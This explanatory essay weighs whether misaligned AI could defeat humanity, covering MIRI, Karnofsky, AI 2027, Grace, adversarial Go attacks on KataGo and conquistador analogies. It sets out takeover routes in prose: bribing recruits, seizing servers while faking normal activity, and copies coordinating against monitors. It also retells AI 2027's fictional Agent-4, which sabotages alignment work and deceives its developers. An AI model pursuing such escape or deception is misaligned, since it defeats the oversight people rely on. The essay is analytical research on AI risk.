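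How much a lead matters depends on the speed of progress. Suppose two projects follow the same path eight weeks apart. If capability on some scale doubles every four months, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower, which probably wouldn't decide a war. If it doubles every week, the leader is 256 times as capable. The ratio stays constant as long as the doubling time does, and it keeps growing only if the doubling time keeps shrinking. The forecast that a lead will become unbeatable therefore depends on progress accelerating. Researchers can check whether this is happening by tracking the pace of progress and the gap between the leading developers.

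### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares, its president, are more confident than Bostrom. According to the publisher's description of their 2025 book, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, a superintelligence would crush humanity in a contest that "wouldn't even be close". Their chapter on the fight is titled "We'd Lose".

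*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't claim to know how AI would prevail, but it distinguishes hard calls from easy calls. Steven Adler's review explains the distinction with one of the book's examples, in which anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt but nobody can predict where each molecule will end up. The book treats the fate of humanity as an easy call. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the book's one easy call as the prediction that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

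The usual example is chess. AISafety.info, an educational website, uses the example of a beginner playing the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. The beginner can predict that Carlsen will win but not which moves he will make, because anyone who could reliably predict his moves would play as well as he does. Yudkowsky has used an example in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can be confident of reaching the airport even though he can't tell which way the car will turn at the next junction.

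This reasoning is sound, and the prediction can be tested, because "Carlsen will win" is false if the game ends in a draw. But people who make such predictions know several things that they don't know about a superintelligence.

People who predict that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game know his record and know that he wants to win. Carlsen has beaten many strong opponents, whereas no superintelligence has ever faced anyone. MIRI's researchers think the instrumental convergence thesis lets them predict that an AI system would prevail without knowing what it wants, but this works only if the system's goals are ambitious enough.

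People can also expect the stronger chess player to win because chess leaves room for skill and the sides start out equal. According to AISafety.info, the argument that AI would win works only where the space of possible strategies is so large and complex that a better player can find surprisingly effective ones. At noughts and crosses, even a genius can't beat a careful child. A chess player who begins without a queen may lose to someone much weaker, as titotal recalls from childhood games against his father in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* In a conflict with AI, humans would begin with the power stations, the factories and the armies.

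To predict that a system will reach its goal, a forecaster must know both what the goal is and that the system can overcome the resistance it faces. For example, a thermostat holds a room at 20°C by switching the heating on and off in a pattern that nobody can forecast, yet anyone can predict the room's temperature without assuming that the thermostat is intelligent. That prediction fails in a very cold winter if the boiler is too small.

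The disputed condition is the one about room for skill. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that the real world favours the smarter side even more than chess does, because it offers many more options. Defenders could prepare for many kinds of attack and still miss the one used against them. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that chess is a poor model because large social systems may be too complex for any intelligence to control. A chess player sees the whole board and knows every rule, while a general or a finance minister acts on partial information and often gets unintended results.

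This objection seems stronger against some forms of victory than others. To run the world economy by manipulating humans, an AI system would have to predict how millions of people would react, but it would have much less to predict if it tried to kill most people with a pathogen.

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book don't reject its forecast that a superintelligence would defeat humanity. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* grants that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions unsettled: whether a misaligned AI would succeed, how hard alignment is, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

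### Two hundred years of research a week

Apart from the comparison with chess, MIRI offers a reason to expect a superintelligence to win. It asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In one week they would do about 190 years of thinking. MIRI rounds this to two hundred years of scientific progress and compares the resulting war to a 21st-century army fighting an 11th-century one. The scientists would cover the thousand years between those armies in a little over five weeks.

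The figure of 10,000 is based on the speed of transistors, which switch millions to billions of times faster than the connections between neurons. MIRI also expects AI systems to spend little time at human level. In the board game Go, AI programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days of training without human games.

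Thinking is only one part of research, however. Engineers also have to grow cells, fire rockets and wait for materials to fail. MIRI accepts that a civilisation which thinks 10,000 times faster won't necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster, just as a car 100 times faster wouldn't make a shopping trip 100 times shorter. How much this matters is easy to calculate. If a share *w* of a project's time goes on waiting for the physical world, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

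1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

With *s* = 10,000 and *w* = 10%, the result is about 10, so the thousand years of progress take a century instead of five weeks. With *w* = 1%, they take about ten years. An advantage of that size could still be enough to win a war, but people would have years to notice and react.

MIRI answers that clever thinkers can reduce *w*. Google's programmers test several designs a day because testing is easy for them, while designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations because they get few chances to test. A mind that thinks fast enough would find every test slow, and could plan everything as carefully as a space probe. It would also prefer to build very small machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments, build and attack much faster than anything of human size. Such machines could copy themselves, and one copy would become more than eight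 billion after only 33 doublings.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling superintelligence to flying to Mars, and conclude that humans will fail to control an AI system they can't safely test. Adler, explaining the comparison, mentions the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because its designers didn't perfectly anticipate the conditions it would meet. But an AI system attempting its first takeover couldn't rehearse it either, so the comparison also gives some reason to doubt that AI would win easily.

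MIRI thinks a superintelligence could get around that by preparing many takeover attempts at once, only one of which would have to work. If it made twenty independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. But independence is a demanding assumption, because attempts that rely on the same false belief would fail together, and the first failure might alert the defenders to the rest. MIRI replies that a superintelligence would make itself indispensable or undetectable before it attacked. If MIRI is right, many people would notice nothing until it was too late, and others would notice but depend on the system too heavily to switch it off.

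A reader on the forum LessWrong complained that *The problem* implicitly assumes a very fast jump to superintelligence and leaves out steps that a slower one would require. If people had two years with AI systems of roughly human ability before anything stronger arrived, they might not solve alignment, but they could use those systems for research and defence. A forecast of AI victory would need a reason why that wouldn't be enough.

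Several premises of the argument from quality are open to testing well before a superintelligence exists:

- whether a more capable player still wins when information is hidden and the other side has more resources;
- how much of the time in biology, engineering and weapons research goes on physical experiments, and whether simulation reduces it;
- whether AI systems pass quickly through the human range in practical fields such as negotiation or laboratory work, as they did in Go;
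- whether AI systems can keep a long plan secret from people who are looking for it.

### Enough ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they never become much more intelligent than people. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, he asks readers to suppose only that AI systems can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer, and that for some reason they coordinate to overthrow humanity. He argues that they could win because there would be so many of them.

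Developing an AI system takes far more computation than running it afterwards. Whoever trains the first human-level system therefore already owns enough hardware to run a great many copies. In a footnote, Karnofsky assumes that training takes about 10^30 operations and that one copy needs about 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so:

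10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million copies, each running for a year

Karnofsky estimates that copies of an AI system could do about 300 million years' worth of work. That is a year's work for 300 million people, or about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the number in the US armed forces, including reserves. He regards this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the same machines.

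Both inputs come from a report by Ajeya Cotra on when transformative AI might arrive. The computation assumed for running each copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and the computation assumed for training is about ten times what the report expects to be available in 2036, the year in which his example takes place. He chose these figures to fit a fairly early arrival of human-level AI, and notes that a later arrival would mean more copies.

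An earlier arrival makes it smaller. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is 2,000 times less than Karnofsky assumed. Grok 4 was not a human-level system in his sense, but the figure shows what a leading developer was spending. Suppose that a human-level system could come out of a training run of that size:

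| Operations per second for one copy | Copies for a year, 5 × 10^26 to train | Copies for a year, 10^30 to train |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.6 million | 3.2 billion |
| 10^14 (Karnofsky's figure) | 160,000 | 320 million |
| 10^15 | 16,000 | 32 million |

His own figure for running costs reduces the population to about 160,000. That is roughly the workforce of one large technology company, and less than a tenth of the US armed forces. Nobody would expect a group to overpower civilisation because it had that many members.

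The smaller figure of 160,000 copies doesn't refute Karnofsky. The copies wouldn't sleep, so at human pace they would do the work of about 700,000 people on a 40-hour week. A developer also has more hardware than the figure allows for. If the training run had lasted three months, the same machines could run about 630,000 copies at once for as long as they stayed on, and companies need additional machines to serve their customers. It takes eleven doublings to get from 160,000 copies to 320 million.

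But it does change what the argument has to prove. Hundreds of millions of copies on the first day would rival the population of a large country. If there were only 160,000, the AI side would have to grow first, and people could notice and cut off the chips, electricity and money it needed. People who expect human-level AI very soon, on roughly today's hardware, can't also assume that it will arrive in Karnofsky's numbers. They have to assume rapid growth afterwards or rely on the argument about superior intelligence.

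### From a large population to a victory

An obvious objection is that people could turn off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AI systems, and thinks they would need somewhere safe from interference, which he calls an "AI headquarters".

He suggests several ways AI systems could get a headquarters. They could recruit people with bribes, threats or honest promises of better treatment after a takeover, and those people could rent servers and buy property in their own names. Or the systems could exploit security holes in a company's computers and fake evidence of normal work while using the company's machines for themselves. If armies had already put AI in charge of drones, the systems could defend some territory or strike a deal with a government. From a headquarters, they could build factories, develop weapons and infiltrate other computer systems. Before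 long, the headquarters might be dangerous enough that states would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries now.

Karnofsky thinks keeping human-level AI scarce wouldn't remove the danger, because plenty of computing power would still be for sale. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped system could hire a few people, rent servers and multiply, and from outside this might look like an ordinary investment firm.

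Karnofsky claims that AI systems could defeat everyone, not that they would do so easily. Their victory could be slow and difficult. In his scenario, they wait, behave well most of the time and build up their strength, like people in a country heading for revolution who avoid hopeless early attacks. He expects some warning signs, but civil wars have them too, and people can go from grumbling to fighting very fast once they see a chance to win together.

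The argument depends on AI systems taking the same side. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so none can dominate. He answers that if the AI systems cooperate, only their total strength against that of humans matters. He says little about how they would cooperate, beyond remarking that they could open email accounts and write to each other. That would be easier than trusting each other. Like human conspirators, they would have to trust strangers who might be informers, and they would have to do so while their developers could read their messages, reset their memories or plant copies that report to humans. Copies of one system might trust each other more readily than people do, but they would also share its weaknesses, so a method that caught one might catch them all.

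Karnofsky's premises are more concrete than those about superintelligence, and measurements could settle many of them. Engineers can measure how many copies of an AI system a computing centre runs and how much each copy earns. Security researchers can test whether an AI system can rent servers, hire people and hide its activity from the machines' owner. Developers can also have AI systems monitor other AI systems and measure how often the monitors cover up misconduct. If the monitors nearly always report it, a large population of AI systems looks much less likely to unite.

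### A story in which the decisive moment is a vote

Another way to argue for an AI victory is to describe it month by month, so that readers can look for the point where they would expect people to win. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, did this in *AI 2027*, a scenario he published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research during 2027. A Chinese competitor is only a couple of months behind.

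By the autumn, OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human, but it is misaligned. Researchers find evidence of this when they add random noise to its workings and its results on some alignment tasks improve, which suggests it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. The evidence leaks to the press, the public is alarmed, and a small committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using the system.

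In one of the two endings, the committee narrowly votes to continue because the evidence isn't conclusive and a pause could hand the lead to China. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice, and robot factories spread under its direction. It makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart in a treaty that both governments believe is a peace agreement. In 2030 the AI systems release biological weapons that silently infect nearly everyone and then kill them within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors.

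The attack in 2030 meets almost no resistance, but human opposition has failed long before, when a committee votes to keep Agent-4 running. Its members know about the danger and could still switch Agent-4 off, but they fear a human rival more. In the scenario's other ending, the committee votes the other way. Researchers cut the copies of Agent-4 off from each other, establish that it has been deceiving them, shut it down, and train more transparent systems in its place. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore depict human defeat as avoidable if people act before resistance becomes useless.

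A scenario doesn't establish how likely its events are. Every added detail makes the exact story less probable, and a story written to end in human defeat will tend to include whatever that ending requires. A scenario does show where the argument is vulnerable, and one reader used it effectively for that purpose.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in July 2025 that the scenario lets the leading AI grow almost unlimited in power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves. He argued that if AI systems can cover the land with robot factories by 2030, the world should also be able to equip its buildings with air filters, virus sensors and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps. He added that AI tools can help programmers find and fix software flaws before an attacker uses them, and that people could have their own AI assistants to warn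 them of manipulation. If defenders have tools comparable to the attacker's, a plague that kills nearly everyone in an afternoon becomes much harder to cause.

The scenario contains a partial answer to Buterin. In its bad ending, the second-strongest AI system is Chinese, and it joins the conspiracy. The governments have plenty of advanced technology, but they rely on Agent-5 and its allies to design it and to tell them what they need. Comparable tools protect people only if some of those tools really serve their interests. The filters and lamps in Buterin's reply also protect people only once they are installed, which takes time, and a population that doesn't believe in the threat may not pay to install them.

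Both sides make claims that people can check before 2030. One is about whether a company or government will stop using its best AI system if the evidence against the system is strong but inconclusive and a competitor is close behind. Others are about technology, including how fast cities can install protection against airborne disease and whether AI helps defenders of software more than attackers. The scenario's bad ending also requires a developer to let a suspect system design its own successor without an independent check, and any developer can say now whether it would allow that.

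## How far does superior intelligence go against an opponent who fights back?

People who expect an easy AI victory assume that a sufficiently intelligent system could acquire whatever else it needed to win. Their critics reply that intelligence is only one source of power and often isn't enough to overcome the others. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the software developer Maciej Cegłowski imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking knows a great deal about how cats behave, but if this one refuses, he can't persuade it to get in.

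Cegłowski expected people to object that the example was unfair because Hawking was disabled. He answered that an AI system would also begin without a body, on a server somewhere, and would have to get what it wanted by talking. In another version, the cat belongs to Einstein, whom Cegłowski describes as burly and muscular. Einstein could try to grab it, but his intelligence would not help him then, and the cat might do quite well. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* repeated the example in June 2026.

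The cat example is a good answer to the claim that a clever enough mind can persuade anyone of anything, but it is weaker evidence about who would win. People, unlike cats, can understand an offer, so an AI system that needed physical work done could approach thousands of people and hire the few who agreed. An owner who fails with a cat can also try again later with tuna or a sedative. Cats lose most of the contests that matter to them, since people decide where they live and whether they breed.

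### Where human power comes from

Other people caught the tuna and developed the sedative, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts raises a similar objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She attributes human power mainly to shared knowledge, as do some participants in the discussion of Bostrom's book. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what everyone between her time and his worked out, and from banks and phones that let strangers cooperate, rather than from thinking better than Alice.

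If Grace is right, a system somewhat more intelligent than any one person won't produce better weapons than a whole society can. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a scientist renowned for his intelligence.

Grace still thinks AI systems could prevail, and guesses that they would be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. But much of a person's power depends on what society allows them to do, such as own property, sign contracts and hold office. AI systems might have none of those rights, and their earnings might go to their owners. The total amount of AI labour matters too. Grace thinks systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. This view is compatible with Karnofsky's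 argument from numbers, but much less so with the idea that a single brilliant system could prevail.

Grace also doubts that intelligence is decisive among people. Americans with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected representatives are only slightly more intelligent than the people they represent. These comparisons would reveal little if humans were too alike, so Grace uses chess to show that they differ enormously in at least one kind of thinking. About 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale separate the best players from the worst. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with that lead should lose about one game in 100,000, counting a draw as half a loss. If thinking counted for as much in politics and business as it does in chess, a few brilliant people would presumably run everything.

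That evidence comes from societies whose laws protect ordinary people from being robbed by cleverer ones, and an AI system trying to take over wouldn't respect those laws. It is also weak evidence about minds far outside the human range. But it does undermine the assumption that an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh any disadvantage in money, allies and trust. Grace says she knows of no reason to believe that.

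### Long plans and short tasks

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that superior intelligence helps less as plans extend further into the future. They expect AI to surpass people at programming, hacking and parts of scientific discovery, which they call short-term goals because someone can judge the product on its own merits. An engineer, for example, can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge. But nobody can confidently assess a ten-year strategy for a company or a country until it has been carried out, and a takeover would require that kind of strategy. Longer plans depend more on accidents and on the decisions of many other people. Past some point, they argue, even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

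Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and economists about 1. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. The company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

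AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) offers another explanation of the same figures. Leaders may need charisma as well as intelligence, and if companies have to trade one for the other, they will appoint people who aren't the most intelligent available, even though intelligence helps. An AI system might not face that trade-off. Like Grace's income figures, the Swedish data cover only the human range of intelligence.

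Barak and Edelman also consider who the opponent would be. They compare a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers to a firm run entirely by AI. They argue that the all-AI firm gains an advantage only if its chief executive can find long-range strategies too complex to explain to the human one, and if those strategies work in an unpredictable world. They see little evidence for either. By the same reasoning, an AI system attempting a takeover would face people with their own AI tools, as Buterin also argued.

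AI Impacts finds it unlikely that people with such tools could compete with a superintelligence, because humans are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even at things that are. On this view, Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* argued that a system trained only on short tasks might still acquire a long-term goal. It would then have a reason to do well in training, so that its developers didn't alter that goal, and some of the defenders' own AI tools would be working against them.

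Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could train long-range planners by trial and error. If every step carries a 1% risk of a dead end, a system finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. On the longer task, it would almost never have a success to learn from. When they wrote, this kind of training had achieved little outside games. Developers have since built AI agents, so this part of their argument has held up least well.

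### Twelve bounces of a pinball

For some systems, the limit on foresight follows from physics. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a slightly wrong measurement soon produces a completely wrong prediction. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simple case. A ball bounces without friction between three round discs, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from its neighbours. Because the discs are curved, two balls that start on almost the same path leave a disc at slightly different angles and drift apart before they reach the next one. Every bounce multiplies the distance between them by at least

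2 × (gap between discs) / (radius of a disc) = 2 × 5 / 2 = 5

Suppose a player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres. The error grows fivefold with each bounce, so it is about 0.04 mm after eight bounces and 2.4 cm after twelve. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics rules out a much better starting measurement, so no amount of intelligence can extend the forecast much beyond twelve bounces.

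Better instruments help surprisingly little before that limit. If a player can tolerate an error of 2 cm, the number of bounces they can predict is

log(2 cm / starting error) / log 5

A starting error of a hundredth of a millimetre allows between four and five bounces. Cutting that error a thousandfold allows nine, and each further thousandfold cut adds only about four more.

According to Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, weather forecasts more than about ten days ahead are worse than a guess based on past weather for the same place. They think some human behaviour may be unpredictable too. Neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts estimates that this typically ruins a prediction in less than a second. So if a superintelligence simulated someone's brain to test which sentences would manipulate them, the simulation would soon stop matching the real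 brain.

How much this would protect people is uncertain. Brains aren't chaotic in every respect, and people predict their friends and colleagues fairly well without simulating their neurons. Advertisers can influence customers without knowing what any particular one will do. Chaos does rule out the most extravagant takeover stories. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI system says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends with the construction of deadly nanofactories. AI Impacts concedes that few people's worries depend on such stories.

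### Winning without seeing far ahead

Some people still become very good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals avoid the parts of the table where the ball's motion is chaotic. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back to them. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* expects a capable AI system to choose plans that likewise don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

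A player can also get around the limit by correcting repeatedly. If the player could nudge Heninger's ball after every bounce, an error of 1 mm would grow to 5 mm, the player would bring it back to 1 mm, and the ball could stay between the discs indefinitely without anyone predicting more than one bounce ahead. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, a chaotic device that will stand upright and behave predictably if it is vibrated fast enough. The essay also argues that chaos can't prevent successful planning in general, because the world was just as chaotic when humans came to dominate it. Chaos would keep people safe only if humans had already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting, and few people who expect science to continue believe that.

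These replies seem right about prediction, but an AI system that had to correct its course constantly would be more vulnerable than one with a perfect long-range plan. It would need up-to-date information and a way to act on it throughout the conflict. Defenders could try to cut off either, and each correction would give them another chance to notice it.

Small advantages can also compound, which is a possible answer to Grace's doubt that intelligence outweighs resources in the end. The gambler's ruin problem in probability shows when this works. Two players bet equal amounts against each other until one has all the money. The table gives the AI side's chance of winning everything if it starts with 1% of the money.

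| Chance of winning each bet | If its money covers ten bets | If its money covers one bet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 51% | 33% | 4% |
| 55% | 87% | 18% |

A player who wins 55% of the bets will probably overcome a hundredfold disadvantage if they can survive some early losses. If their first loss would eliminate them, they will probably fail. A real conflict has no fixed odds or equal stakes, and people can refuse to keep playing, so these percentages aren't forecasts. But the example suggests that much depends on whether an AI system could make many small gains that nobody thought worth opposing. A system that people shut down after its first hostile act would have little time to build on its advantage.

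### Weighing skill against a head start

Games let us measure how large a head start skill can overcome. In chess, the stronger side can start without a knight, a rook or a queen, conventionally valued at three, five and nine pawns. The largest handicap at which it still wins half its games shows how much material its extra skill is worth.

How much material a skill advantage can make up for depends on the opponent as well as on the stronger player. A beginner makes far more mistakes for the stronger side to exploit than a master does, so improving the defenders' play has much the same effect as giving them more pieces. An estimate based on games against beginners therefore doesn't apply to games against experts, let alone to a conflict over power stations.

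In Go, players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Go has handicaps too, which let the weaker player place several stones before the game begins. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) state in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a human professional with a nine-stone handicap would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or AI. A competent player with a large enough head start can therefore beat an opponent whose skill is far beyond the human level.

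### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues' main result concerns games without a handicap. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. The attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any player, but during training it could give positions to a copy of KataGo and see how it would respond.

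Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained another attacker, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The new attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo clearly superhuman. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

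KataGo beats professionals and the attacker beats KataGo, but the attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. These players therefore can't be ranked in a single order of strength.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start with which a professional should always win. Other people have used the trick against the programs Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

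A human can therefore defeat a far stronger system that has every material advantage, if the human knows its weakness. But people had played and studied with KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. Finding it took a specially trained program that practised against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn between games. Defenders might have such a copy of a hostile system if its developer cooperated, but probably not if the system had rewritten itself after escaping. The result should also worry anyone who plans to use AI systems to guard other AI systems, because the guards may have exploitable flaws too.

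### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained the ring trick. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program, using a slight variation on the trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough defences would work. They trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo, whose developers had kept adding trick positions to its training. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. The attacker in each row uses some form of the ring trick.

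| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

One attacker exploited an unrelated weakness by getting the December 2023 version to give away two stones for nothing. It won 91% of games when that version searched 512 steps per move, which is already enough for superhuman play.

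Tseng and colleagues next trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat every earlier attacker, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games against it at 512 steps. In their last experiment, they replaced the program's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, and the ring trick still worked. They suspect that self-play is the cause of the weakness, since training a program only against itself does little to make it explore positions that it doesn't normally create.

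Attackers won less often than before the first repair, and the arms race made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so the tests don't establish whether today's KataGo has the same weakness. They do show that developers who knew exactly what the flaw was, and had a year and a half to work on it, hadn't removed it, even though beginners can learn to avoid the trick from a short explanation.

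### What games leave out

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted in Mind Matters (2021), calls games "a very, very unusual thing". Both players can see the whole board, whereas people in a struggle over control might not know that it had begun. A hidden opponent is much harder to practise against than KataGo was. An AI system would have the same difficulty, because it couldn't be sure which of its messages people were reading or which apparent opportunities were traps.

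Games also have fixed rules, which don't allow KataGo to bribe its opponent or the opponent to win by unplugging it. MIRI argues that removing the rules gives the cleverer side more room to surprise people, but it also lets the weaker side use advantages unrelated to skill, such as control of the building that houses the computer. Barak and Edelman point out that a program learning chess can return to an earlier position and try a different move, which isn't possible after a failed coup.

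Finally, Go has only two players, while a conflict between AI systems and people would involve governments, companies and other AI systems, any of which could change sides. A system with few resources could win by recruiting some of them, which is how several of the takeover stories begin. But every recruit would learn something about the plan and could report it, and if a system seemed close to winning, rivals who normally distrust each other would have a reason to unite against it.

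## What does history show about stronger parties facing people who refuse?

Recruits, informers and rivals who changed sides decided some of the most lopsided conflicts in history, and chess and Go have no equivalent to them. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 Spanish soldiers, and two years later he held the ruins of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. With 168 men, Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the Inca empire in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized several of the main ports around the Indian Ocean between 1507 and 1515.

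### Three conquests

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses these cases to argue against the idea that taking over the world requires more power than the rest of the world combined, which he considers too simple. Cortés had about a thousandth as many soldiers as Tenochtitlan, which also controlled a large empire of subject states, and most of Spain's strength stayed in Europe.

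The invaders had better technology, including ocean-going ships and, in the Americas, steel, horses and gunpowder. Kokotajlo doubts that this was enough. Armoured men could still die, gunpowder was scarce, and Afonso's opponents had weapons much like his own. Kokotajlo argues that if Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his equipment and then gone home, those warriors wouldn't have conquered Mexico. He thinks experience was the missing factor. The Portuguese had spent about a century building forts along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The invaders had learned whom they could recruit and which promises they could safely break, while the Inca ruler Atahualpa didn't expect Pizarro to kidnap him.

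If that is right, an AI system would need about the same advantage over its opponents that Cortés had over his. It wouldn't need miraculous weapons or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. Kokotajlo also suggests that the war might be between people with AI advisers and people without them, and that the advisers might end up in charge of the winning side.

Historians have given the Spaniards less credit for the conquests. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), ranks epidemic disease and divisions among native peoples above steel weapons as causes. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities besieged Tenochtitlan alongside Cortés, and Kokotajlo himself estimates that native allies made up 98% of the army. Smallpox reached the capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor within months. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the Inca ruler before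 Pizarro arrived, and two of the ruler's sons then fought a civil war over the succession. The surviving Spanish accounts are also poor evidence of who did what, because, as Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, they present the conquest as a just war and portray the native population as childlike.

Kokotajlo replies that disease gave Afonso no such help. He adds that even if disease reduced the American empires' strength by 90%, an attacker outnumbered 10,000 to one would still have been outnumbered 1,000 to one. One of his critics answered that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its power, because nobody is left to pass on orders. Neither calculation fits the dates very well, since most of the population loss came in the decades after the conquest. The early epidemics instead weakened the empires by killing rulers at a critical time.

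Kokotajlo responds to the objection that he picked three lucky winners by arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas and that the conquistadors had few failures. But some expeditions failed badly. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Afonso attacked Aden in 1513 and failed, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea to its competitors. The Mapuche, in what is now Chile, destroyed Spanish armies and kept most of their land until the late nineteenth century. Unlike the Aztecs and Incas, they had no capital to occupy and no emperor to capture.

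Some of the conquistadors' advantages have plausible AI equivalents. The Tlaxcalans thought they were using the Spaniards against an old enemy, and a government today might think it was using an AI system that offered it victory over a rival. Disease would be harder to reproduce, because the Spaniards brought smallpox by accident, while an AI system would have to make a pathogen and release it, or wait for some other crisis.

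People now would be less surprised than Atahualpa was, since they have been discussing AI takeover for years. A warning can help a weaker country prepare. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, it copied Western industry and weapons within a few decades and stayed independent. But Western technology was advancing slowly enough then for Japan to catch up.

### Mammoths and emus

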